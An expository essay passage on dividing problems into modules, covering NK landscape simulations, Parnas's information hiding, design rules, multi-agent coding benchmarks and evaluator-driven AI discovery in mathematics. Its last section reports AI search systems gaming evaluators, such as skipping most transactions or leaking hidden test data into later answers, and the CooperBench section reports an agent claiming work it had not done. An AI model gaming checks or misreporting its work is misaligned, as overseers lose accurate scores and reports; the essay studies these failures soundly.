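However, people rarely need the best division, and they can often find a useful one by experiment. If two choices are independent, the effect of changing both is the sum of the effects of changing each. In the example with three pairs, a searcher could use 22 trials to measure the combination with every choice at 0, the six single changes from it and the 15 double changes. Each single change lowers the total by about 0.07. Changing two choices from different pairs lowers it by about 0.13, as expected if they are independent, but changing two from the same pair raises it by 0.1, so the searcher can easily identify the three pairs. The same procedure would take 79 trials for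 12 choices, compared with 4,096 for a full search.

This test can miss a connection that appears only when three choices change together, or one that looks weak at one starting point but is strong at another. Each trial could also require building a prototype. Testing is easier to justify if people will face similar problems again, just as Hora could recover the cost of a new watch design over many watches.

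Describing the problem differently can also remove a bad peak. Suppose the searcher instead chooses whether the two settings in a pair should match and what the first setting should be. A pair at 00 can now move to 11 in one change, because the second setting changes with the first. A pair at 01 or 10 first becomes matched and then moves to 11 if it is not there already. Changing one choice at a time now always finds the best combination. Marengo and Dosi think that organisations help their members partly by giving them shared descriptions of problems, and that a new description can free them from an inferior solution. But somebody who thinks of this description already suspects that the two choices belong together.

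### Are real problems like random landscapes?

The main objection to all these simulations is that real problems are not random. Kauffman drew the links between genes at random because biologists did not know what the links were, but engineers often know which parts of a product affect which others. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) collected published maps of the links in firms and products and found patterns that were far from random. In a car's brake system, for example, the size of the front piston affected seven of the other 12 elements, while the maximum stroke of the booster affected none.

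Rivkin and Siggelkow compared ten such patterns, using 12 choices and the same total number of links each time. They placed a searcher on every combination and let each climb by changing one choice at a time. With an average of two links per choice, the most favourable pattern had 3.4 peaks on average, and 56.4% of searchers reached the best combination. The least favourable had 129.0 peaks, and 3.3% reached it. The average number of links per choice, K, is therefore a poor guide by itself to how hard a problem is.

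In the favourable pattern, only three of the twelve choices influence the others. Once those three are set, each of the remaining nine has a best setting that does not depend on the rest of the nine. The first three can be set in only eight ways, so there can be no more than eight peaks.

The unfavourable pattern reverses the links. For nine of the choices, each one's contribution depends only on that choice, but the contributions of the other three depend on nearly all the choices. Changing one of the nine produces a small, predictable gain or loss, but it also redraws the contributions of up to three other choices, and those effects can easily outweigh the direct one. Such a project might have many specialists whose parts all affect the same few measures, such as weight or cost. Each specialist's work looks self-contained, but nobody can tell whether a change helps without checking those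 measures.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also tested two real patterns of links. The brake system had 13 elements with an average of 3.8 links each. Landscapes with its pattern had 61.2 peaks on average, compared with 53.0 for random patterns with four links per element. A Kodak project to design a cartridge had 14 tasks averaging 2.5 links each, and its pattern produced 57.6 peaks, compared with 53.3 for random patterns with three links per task. Both real patterns produced more peaks than random ones with slightly more links, so these two examples give no reason to think that random links exaggerate the difficulty.

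Some evidence also comes from biology. Chen and Tang cite a large laboratory experiment on evolution that identified 514 local peaks, of which only 74 had high fitness, so a searcher who stopped at a random peak would usually have stopped at a poor one. Ethiraj and Levinthal also report that their results were similar when they drew the contributions from other probability distributions.

But even with real patterns of links, the simulations use random scores, so a searcher in an NK landscape has no theory and can only try things. An engineer can calculate how a larger piston will affect braking, and may see at once that it needs a different booster. The results therefore probably exaggerate how often experts get stuck on familiar problems, and apply better to new problems that nobody understands well. In another respect the model makes search too easy, because most of these searchers get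 an exact score after every trial, while an architect may wait years to learn how well a house works. The model also fixes the list of choices in advance. Marengo and Dosi acknowledge that this leaves out one benefit of dividing work, since a specialist who takes on a module may find a way to divide it further.

### NK models of AI-assisted science

Researchers have recently used NK landscapes to study how AI might affect scientific discovery. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, each pick is productive with probability β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be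 at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and it approaches that limit only when productive hypotheses are rare. In Luuk's six scenarios, it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

Tests also take time, which limits the speed of even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis. Such an agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. But Luuk defines intelligence as choosing the best next step, so this limit does not cover two other ways to save time. An agent that understood how choices fit together might change several at once and avoid some of the tests, and a well-divided problem might allow many tests to run at the same time.

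In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) directly study the division of a problem by simulating 100 scientists who all work on the same one, which has 20 choices. AI can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. In each round, a scientist may copy a more successful neighbour, ask the AI for advice or try changing one choice within their own expertise. They keep a change only if it raises their total score, but an unsuccessful attempt still uses the round.

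The simplest AI recommends the most successful scientist's settings for ten choices, without considering how they fit the user's other ten. This helped when scientists used the AI in moderation and at least 80% of the influences on each choice, counting its own setting, came from the same half of the problem. At 70% or less, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Scientists wasted rounds on advice that did not suit the rest of their work, and they had fewer different approaches to learn from.

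As in the earlier simulations, communities that improved quickly could end up worse off. Communities with the AI were ahead in the first tenth of the simulation, whether each scientist could explore five choices alone or 15. At the end, those with narrow expertise still had a small advantage, but those with broad expertise often did worse than similar communities without AI, because they had settled too early on a solution they might otherwise have improved.

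Fazelpour and colleagues also tried having the AI recommend the settings of a randomly chosen scientist from the top tenth. This preserved more variety, but it still helped only when the two halves were largely separate. An AI that considered each scientist's whole situation and suggested the single most useful change helped in a much wider range of cases. It is a lot to assume that an AI could do this, because much of what a laboratory does is never written down, but the pattern of results was the same when the AI sometimes made mistakes. The gains were larger when scientists spent more of their time on the ten choices the AI could not advise on.

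## What must be agreed before modules can be worked on separately?

An NK landscape fixes in advance which choices affect which others, but engineers can often change this. If a car company settles the positions of the seat bolts before anyone starts work, the seat team and the floor team no longer need to discuss them, but the company gives up any better car that would have needed the bolts elsewhere. The bolt positions are part of an interface, meaning what the designers of one module may know about and rely on in another. They are also a design rule, a decision fixed in advance that the designers of all modules must follow so that they can work separately.

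### Hiding the decisions that may change

In the early 1970s, writers on modular programming told programmers to define their interfaces well but seldom explained where to draw the boundaries. Parnas (1972) addresses this question in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* by dividing one small program into modules in two ways. The program indexes titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end to produce every "circular shift", then prints the shifts of all the titles in alphabetical order. "The Architecture of Complexity" would have four entries, including "Complexity The Architecture of", so a reader could find it under any of its words.

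Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program by processing steps. One module reads the titles and stores them in memory, another lists the circular shifts, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in sequence. Each step works directly on the tables that earlier steps left in memory.

His alternative puts the storage of titles in its own module, and no other module depends on how it stores them. To get the third letter of the second word of title 5, a programmer writes CHAR(5, 2, 3), and the storage module returns the letter. The circular shifter works the same way. Other modules can get any letter of any shift from it without depending on whether it stores the shifts in a table or computes them when needed.

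Suppose the programmers saved space by packing four characters into each unit of memory, and now want one character per unit because that is faster. In the division by steps, the input module has to store the titles differently. The shifting module records where each shift starts in memory, so its addresses are wrong. The alphabetising and printing modules read the stored characters, so they have to change too. Parnas concludes that the change affects every module. In his alternative, the programmers rewrite the storage module, and CHAR(5, 2, 3) still gives the same letter.

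He compares the two divisions on five possible changes.

| Change | Modules affected, division by steps | Modules affected, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | 1 | 1 |
| Titles no longer all kept in main memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Characters packed differently | all 5 | 1 |
| Circular shifts stored in full, not as an index | 3 | 1 |
| Alphabetising on request, not all at once | at least 2 | 1 |

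Parnas called his principle information hiding. He advised programmers to start with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He advised against starting from a flow chart of the program's steps.

The two divisions could produce the same running program, with the same data in the same tables, so no one could tell which division the programmers had used by measuring the program's coupling. The divisions differ in who has to know what, which affects how soon people can work separately. In the division by steps, the groups have to design the shared tables together, which is a major part of the whole job. In the other division, they mostly have to agree on the names of some functions and the kinds of values those functions take and return.

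Parnas's argument rests on one example, an index program that he says a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he chose the five changes himself. Other changes would suit his division less well. If the index had to print some words in italics, for example, the input module would have to read the italics, the storage module and the circular shifter pass them on, and the printing module print them. Hiding a decision protects the other modules only if someone guessed correctly that the decision might change.

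Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface. It specified an order for the circular shifts that the other modules did not need. This ruled out a circular shifter that produced the shifts in alphabetical order and so left the alphabetising module with nothing to do. An interface can therefore cause problems by specifying too much as well as too little.

### Design rules and the IBM System/360

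Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School turned ideas like these into an economic theory in their book *Design Rules* (2000). According to *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007), a history of Clark's research, they held that the rules for a modular product must cover its architecture, interfaces and tests. The architecture defines the modules and what each one does. The tests are used to choose between versions of a module and to check that the modules work together.

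A modular project then has three stages, whereas a project without modules has only one. First, the architects write the rules, which every team can see. Next, each team works on its own module and can make the remaining choices without telling the others, as long as it follows the rules. Finally, somebody puts the modules together and tests the whole system.

Baldwin and Clark's main case is the IBM System/360, a family of computers that IBM designed between 1961 and 1966. IBM had been selling several separate product lines, and a customer who bought a new machine often had to pay for reprogramming. Programs written for one System/360 processor would run on the others, so the instructions a program could use were a design rule, while the designers of each processor could decide how to carry them out. IBM also standardised the connections for equipment such as disk drives.

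IBM nearly failed at several points in the change to a single modular line, and Baldwin and Clark credit its success to heroic efforts by a few managers and engineers. An earlier attempt would probably have gone worse. The first computers had closely connected designs because nobody yet knew which interactions between the parts a designer could safely restrict. In Simon's terms, the engineers had to understand a strongly coupled system before they could make it nearly decomposable.

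The standard connections also allowed other companies to compete with IBM. Many of IBM's engineers knew the rules, and some left for companies that made disk drives and memory to plug into IBM's computers. These products were always cheaper than IBM's own and often faster. By 1980, according to Baldwin and Clark, more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems.

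### What is it worth to replace one part at a time?

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three general purposes for dividing a design into modules: making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and allowing for an uncertain future. In their best-known mathematical argument, which concerns uncertainty, they treat a new design as an option because the company can use it but does not have to.

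Suppose a company redesigns a product. Let X be the value of the new design minus the value of the old one, and suppose that X follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The company adopts the new design if it is better and otherwise keeps the old one. Before the cost of the attempt, its expected gain is

E[max(X, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Now suppose that the product consists of j equal and independent modules, and that the company can accept or reject each new module separately. The variances of independent amounts add up, so each module has a variance of σ²/j and a standard deviation of σ/√j. The expected gain from all the modules is

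j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j.

Four modules therefore double the expected gain, and 25 modules multiply it by five. The average new module is no better than before, but the company gains because it can keep the good ones and reject the bad ones, regardless of how the redesign went overall.

Baldwin illustrates this with a four-component computer. Each new component is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If two turn out better and two worse, a company that must accept all four or none gains nothing, while one that can choose keeps the two better components and gains $40. Averaged over all 16 possible outcomes, the expected gain is $15 for the undivided design and $40 for the modular one. The ratio is about 2.7, not the 2 that a normal distribution would give, because each component's value can only rise or fall by exactly $20.

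Baldwin and Clark also describe a thought experiment in which going from one module to 25, roughly the change that System/360 made, multiplies the value by 25 instead of five. Making several designs for each module can account for the difference. If a company makes 25 versions of each of the 25 modules and keeps the best version of each, its expected gain is nearly 25 times that of a single attempt at the undivided product. But this takes as much design work as 25 attempts at the whole product, which would themselves multiply the gain by about five. For the same amount of work, dividing the product into modules again multiplies the expected gain by about five.

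The square-root rule depends on the modules being independent. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, point out that the values of real modules are correlated with each other, and that if the correlation is perfect and the risks are equal, splitting adds nothing unless the modules are also cheaper or better. With a correlation of r between every pair of modules, the rule becomes

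gain from splitting = √(j / (1 + (j − 1)r)).

If the correlation r is 0.5, four modules raise the expected gain by only 26%. Such a correlation could arise if all the new components depended on the same untried chip or the same guess about what customers want.

The formula also leaves out the cost of writing the rules and testing the assembled product. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, note that the cost of the rules usually rises with the number of modules. Suppose that an undivided redesign has an expected gain of $16 million, and that each module adds $2 million to the cost of rules and tests. The net gain in millions is then 16√j − 2j. It peaks at $32 million with 16 modules, twice the gain from the undivided design, and falls to zero with 64. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtract the cost of creating the architecture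 and also account for the cost of experimenting on each module and the number of other modules that depend on it.

Splitting can also make the average design worse, for instance if a rule keeps the seat bolts in a bad place. Rodrigues and Armada note that the options can make up for some of this loss, but if designers split a product without understanding how its parts interact, the result may be worth less than the original.

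The model is also hard to use because companies rarely know σ. They can't look up the past volatility of a disk drive's design as an investor can look up that of a share. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues applied the model to Parnas's index program, and their results agreed with his conclusions. This check is useful but was fairly easy to pass, since they knew beforehand which design Parnas preferred. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why modules are worth having than as a way to calculate how many to make.

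### Do organisations look like their products?

The mirroring hypothesis is that boundaries between teams or firms follow the boundaries between modules, since modules let teams work separately. Lyra Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 cases in 2016 and found mirroring in about two-thirds of them. In some of the exceptions, a buyer and a supplier designed a part together and shared what they knew, with no apparent loss of efficiency. Firms can therefore depart from mirroring, and following it too strictly can do harm.

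Software makes the comparison easier because researchers can trace which files depend on which. In *Exploring the Duality*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak compared products from different kinds of organisation and found evidence that a product's structure is related to that of the organisation that made it. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak looked at the core of each system, a large group of components that all depend on one another directly or indirectly. Open, distributed organisations tended to produce systems with smaller cores than closed organisations whose programmers worked in one place, although core size varied widely even among systems that did the same job.

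This association does not show which causes which. Programmers who rarely meet may write more separate modules because they have to. Or perhaps only software with a small core attracts distant volunteers, since they can improve one part without learning the rest.

Mirroring can make the rules hard to change. Rebecca Henderson and Clark studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon chips. Kasper, one of the leading firms, examined a new machine from Canon and concluded that it was a copy of its own. Kasper's engineers had missed that Canon linked the components in a new way, because they judged the machine by criteria developed for their own product. The firm eventually disappeared from the market. Henderson and Clark argued that once a design is established, a firm builds its departments and lines of communication around the design's interfaces and comes to take those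 interfaces for granted. *From Manufacturing to Design* doubts that this happens everywhere, since architects have kept finding new arrangements of floors, windows and doors for centuries.

Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt described in 2001 how some firms avoid Kasper's mistake. Aircraft engine makers bought control systems from specialist suppliers but kept their own engineers who understood those systems. Some parts of an engine improve faster than others, and a new control system may affect the rest of the engine in ways that the old interface did not cover. A firm that knew only its own modules could follow every rule and still not notice that the rules needed to change.

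### Who writes the rules?

The people who write the rules must share their decisions with one another, although the module teams can later hide theirs. According to Gamba and Fusari, a designer must know all the dependencies to write the full set of rules. This takes research, which is itself strongly coupled because the best place for one boundary depends on where the others go.

Knowing all the dependencies is hard. Twenty modules form 190 pairs. Even if the architects were 99% likely to judge each pair correctly, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one mistake. Integration and testing therefore have to check the rules as well as whether every team followed them, because the rules may be wrong. Baldwin warns that splitting a design before its dependencies are well understood can lead to delays or even the failure of the whole system. Intel's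 Itanium groups had this kind of trouble.

The architects can list dependencies more reliably for a product that already exists. Indexes of the kind Parnas's program produced were familiar, so he could name the design decisions that might change. The designers of an entirely new product may have to build an undivided version first to find out what affects what.

The time spent writing the rules also limits how much time modules can save. Suppose the architects need a year to write the rules, twenty teams then spend six months on their modules, and integration takes another six months. The project lasts two years. If the teams worked ten times faster, it would still last more than 18 months. It would be much shorter if the architects could reuse the rules from an earlier product.

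### Coding agents in shared code

AI agents that write code together face the same problem on a small scale. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could add different features to the same program when nobody had written rules for them. The researchers made 652 tasks from 34 groups of features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. They showed that the features in each group were compatible by writing a version of the code that contained all of them and passed all the tests. But the features usually affected overlapping code, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions to the two features conflicted.

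Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the program. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. A small model repaired trivial conflicts, such as different indentation, so that these would not count as failures. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

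Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks when they worked in pairs, roughly half as often as a single agent. Across all five models in the experiment, the success rate was on average 30% lower for pairs than for single agents. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these figures are probably out of date.

Khatua and colleagues also ran a small experiment with more agents, using 46 tasks. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If each agent succeeded independently and at the same rate as in a pair, three agents would succeed about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

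Sending messages did not significantly affect the agents' success, even though some spent as much as 20% of their steps on it. Messages did reduce conflicts in the merged code for four of the five models. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent announced a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

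Those agents had agreed on where each would write, which is only part of an interface. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of code but never discussed which values their code should use for certain settings. Their changes merged without conflict, but the combined code failed the tests. A car company would have the same problem if its two teams agreed on where the seat ended and the floor began, but not on the size of the bolts.

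Many agents also failed to act on what they had agreed or heard. The researchers read 50 failures and attributed 42% to an agent that had heard the other's plan but worked as if the other would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent could not have known, because it had no access to that copy of the code. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as a direct question that got no answer.

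CooperBench is a harsh test of divided work, since its designers chose overlapping features and left out the stage in which somebody writes the rules. The features were also small enough for one agent to handle both, so dividing them offered little benefit. The results are therefore little evidence of how agents perform when they receive a good interface at the start. They do show that these models seldom wrote a complete interface themselves while also doing the work. A few successful pairs came closer by making exact proposals that each agent confirmed before starting. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should exchange things the other can check, such as the exact form of a function, and test the combined code before declaring it safe. In formal mathematics, the precise statement of a lemma can serve this purpose, because a program can check any proof against it.

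Hiding information is easier to enforce with agents than with people. A programmer who can read another module's code may come to rely on details that are not part of its interface. Waites describes a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts the text, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument. The software gives the third agent no way to open the sources. Over 474 small tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabricated material. Waites did not run a controlled comparison with agents that could see everything, so it is unclear how much the restriction helped. Waites also designed the roles and access rules beforehand, so the agents did not have to work out what to hide from one another.

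## Does an automated evaluator make open-ended discovery a well-structured problem?

Agents can rely on each other's work without seeing it if a program, called an evaluator, has tested it. An evaluator also meets the first of Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem, a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. It does not by itself meet the other five, which concern the problem space and the amount of computation. Since 2023, AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and engineering by proposing thousands of candidates and keeping the ones that an evaluator scores highly. How much a test helps depends on what it reveals about an unfinished or faulty answer.

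### Three kinds of evaluator

Suppose ten students share a quiz of ten questions with four options each. They know nothing about the subject but may submit answers as often as they like. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers.

In a pass-or-fail test, the teacher tells them only whether the whole quiz is correct, and they need about half a million submissions on average. With a progress score, the teacher tells them the total mark, so they can change one answer at a time, see how the mark changes, and find every answer within 21 submissions. In a piece test, which works like the clicks of Simon's safe, the teacher marks each question separately. They then need only three submissions (all A, all B and all C), because the answer to any question still marked wrong must be D.

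Only the piece test, which marks each question separately, lets each student take one question and ignore the rest. With only a total mark, the students have to coordinate. If two of them change their answers at the same time and the total stays the same, one may have gained the mark that the other lost.

Unlike the quiz questions, most parts of a larger whole depend on one another. An engine can pass every bench test and still not fit the car. People can therefore work on a part separately only if its test covers everything the other parts rely on.

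In mathematics, a proof checker can provide such a test. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A mathematician can split a long proof into lemmas, state each one exactly, and write "sorry" where a proof is missing. Lean then checks that the main theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Different people or agents can each prove one lemma, since any valid proof of the exact statement will fit. But Lean cannot check whether a statement expresses what the mathematician meant. It also checks the steps of an unfinished proof without showing whether they bring it closer to completion, so within a single lemma it is close to a pass-or-fail test.

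### Searching for programs

Most recent discoveries that relied on an evaluator used a progress score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a problem about graphs, which are points joined by lines called edges. The aim is to give a graph of 50 points as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four edges.

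1. *Propose.* The user supplies a simple program that constructs a graph.
2. *Run.* The evaluator runs the program and collects the graph.
3. *Score.* It counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for any triangles and four-edge loops.
4. *Keep.* The system stores the program with its score and selects some of the better programs.
5. *Vary.* A language model reads these and writes altered versions, which go back to the second step.

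The system alters programs, even though altering the graphs directly would take much less computation per attempt. It does this because many of the best graphs have short descriptions as code, while a great many mediocre graphs at local peaks do not. As with the pairs of choices in the NK landscape, describing the problem differently can remove bad peaks.

Google DeepMind introduced this method in 2023 with FunSearch, which changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of outputs from a small language model. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, changes files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs. Its programs usually search for a construction instead of describing one, and each might have 100 seconds to improve on the best construction found so far. That construction is a stable intermediate form, because later programs can build on it even if the program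 that found it is of no further use.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. It did best when the score changed smoothly. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, under which a near miss scores no better than a wide one.

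A score can rank two candidates without showing how far either is from the best possible one. In one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only modest constructions. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a much better one was possible, without explaining how to make it, and it immediately did far better. Another problem is to find a constant that mathematicians had placed between 1.28 and 1.50992. An evaluator can confirm that a particular function lowers the upper limit, and by October 2026 AI systems had lowered it to 1.50274, closing about 3% of the gap. The evaluator cannot show whether the remaining gap exists because better functions have yet to be found or because nobody has proved a higher lower limit.

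That latest figure comes from *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). In most earlier systems, a fixed rule chose which past programs to show the model. AgentDiscover stores every attempt in a database and lets an agent decide what to look up, what to try next and when to abandon an idea. Its programs would have won seven past contests on AtCoder, a site where people compete to write programs that score well on hard optimisation problems. When the search had stalled, starting a new session with the same database but none of the old conversation made an improvement more likely, probably because the old conversation had kept the agent on its earlier line of reasoning, as can happen to a designer.

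Each of these main results comes from a single run, so small differences between systems are hard to interpret. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, the method with the worst average result from a single run did best when they kept the best of 40. A more basic problem, raised in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), is that most papers do not check whether the search beats the same number of independent proposals from the same model. If the search does no better, the system is learning nothing from the scores and only picking the best of many guesses, and a pass-or-fail test with a high enough threshold would work almost as well.

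### Parallel attempts and divided work

A progress score lets many agents search at the same time, but this is different from dividing the problem. Georgiev and colleagues found good constructions sooner with 20 parallel searchers than with two, but at a greater total cost. On a scheduling task, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four agents reached good solutions sooner than one, but did no better for the same money. In both studies, every searcher worked on complete solutions. *The Little Scientist* (2026) adds that a more deliberate search may be hard to run in parallel, since an agent that forms a hypothesis about why a change should help needs the result before it can form the next one.

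A C compiler that Anthropic's Claude agents built in early 2026 shows what changes once the pieces of a problem can be tested separately. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run.) Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described the project that February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents worked on the same code. Their work was easy to organise at first because the compiler was failing many separate tests and each agent could pick a different one.

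Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel consists of thousands of files, but it could only work or fail as a whole. All the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. The system compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Agents could now look for different faults in different files. The kernel was as large and complicated as before, but the agents could test parts of their work in a kernel whose other files were compiled correctly.

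Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked alone, so the agents also had to test combinations. The method also needs a correct compiler for comparison. A team writing the first compiler for a new language wouldn't have one, so it would be left with one large test that fails for unknown reasons.

### A quick check and a hard search

The Jacobian conjecture shows how little a perfect test can help with the search. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable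 5. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives its three components:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking the two points requires only arithmetic with fractions, and checking the determinant takes only a little longer.

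Finding the map is harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a general map of this size has 360. Its Jacobian determinant has 1,330, and all but one of them must be zero. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao compared these 1,329 equations with the 360 free coefficients and concluded that brute force was very unlikely to have found the example. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to test.

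It is also hard to see what a useful progress score would measure, because each condition is easy to meet by itself. The identity map has a constant determinant, and the map that squares x and leaves y and z alone sends different points to the same place. A candidate that meets one condition perfectly may therefore be no closer to meeting both.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found the example. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he first chooses x + x²y + x³z as the third component, which cannot be part of a reversible map because it has x as a factor. He then makes the other two components as simple as possible in z. The determinant becomes a quadratic in z, and he deals with its z² term, its z term and the remainder in turn, taking the simplest option whenever he has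 a choice. After a few pages of elementary algebra, he arrives at essentially the same map as Alpöge.

Van den Essen's choices replaced an enormous problem space with a very small one, while the test for a counterexample stayed the same. He made those choices after seeing the counterexample, starting from a former student's remark about its third component. Before July 2026, nobody knew that these were the right restrictions. He says it was not at all clear how the example had been found, so Claude may have narrowed the search in a similar way or in a quite different one.

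### A discovery without an automatic test

Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had solved a famous problem without a program to check its answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model disproved this by constructing sets of points with more than n^(1 + ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the proof, verified by the nine mathematicians who published it.

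This problem has an obvious progress score, since a program can count the unit-distance pairs in any set of points it can store. But that score would not have led to this solution. In the published version, ε is about 6 × 10^(−38). A plain square grid already has nearly two unit distances per point, and the proof guarantees more than that only when the number of points has nearly 10^37 digits. No computer could store such a set.

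People working by hand had no sign of progress either. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to build it from a different number system. Any single new system gives essentially the same bound as the old one. The bound improves only with a sequence of increasingly complicated systems, and mathematicians who saw single systems fail had no reason to try a sequence.

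Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If k yes-or-no hints are enough, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try every combination. For this problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample instead of a proof, since few people had seriously looked for one. He guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short. In Simon's terms, the hints turn an ill-structured problem into one an expert can finish, and the model had to find them itself.

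Mathematicians could act as the evaluator because there was only one proof and it was short. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang thought people might have been less willing to check a somewhat longer argument. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that AI has often claimed proofs that were wrong, and that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people than to be right. Nobody could check the thousands of candidates in an AlphaEvolve run this closely.

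*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the Lean proof that followed. This version takes two earlier theorems as given, after their statements were compared by hand with the published sources. The Lean proof made the result more certain but played no part in the discovery.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of many agents, later reached the central idea of the same solution without access to the internet. It took 15 rounds, and the agents could use the partial results, objections and failed attempts from earlier rounds. Its designers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how long they let it run. Still, its agents used intermediate results that no program had scored.

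### High scores for useless answers

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. One task that Oved and colleagues used was to schedule three batches of 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appeared. The highest-scoring program carried out one transaction from each batch and skipped the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best program that completed all the work scored 4,386. Only two of the 40 runs with that search method found this loophole, so a single run would probably not have revealed it. Oved and colleagues kept the false scores in their main results so that others could compare the results with earlier work.

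Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar faults in several evaluators taken from earlier research. One evaluator scored programs that remove noise from a signal. A program that returned only two data points, which is useless, scored 0.926. Once the evaluator required a full-length signal, the best score was 0.795. But the evaluator also rewards smoothness so heavily that the true, noise-free signal scores only 0.727, lower than all five systems in the corrected comparison.

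In another task, programs had to balance a computer system's load without seeing the next workload. Some candidate programs printed the hidden data during testing, and the evaluator passed the printout back to the agent as feedback. Later candidates contained the answers. The score rose from 0.153 to 0.201, which would have looked like ordinary progress to anyone who saw only the scores.

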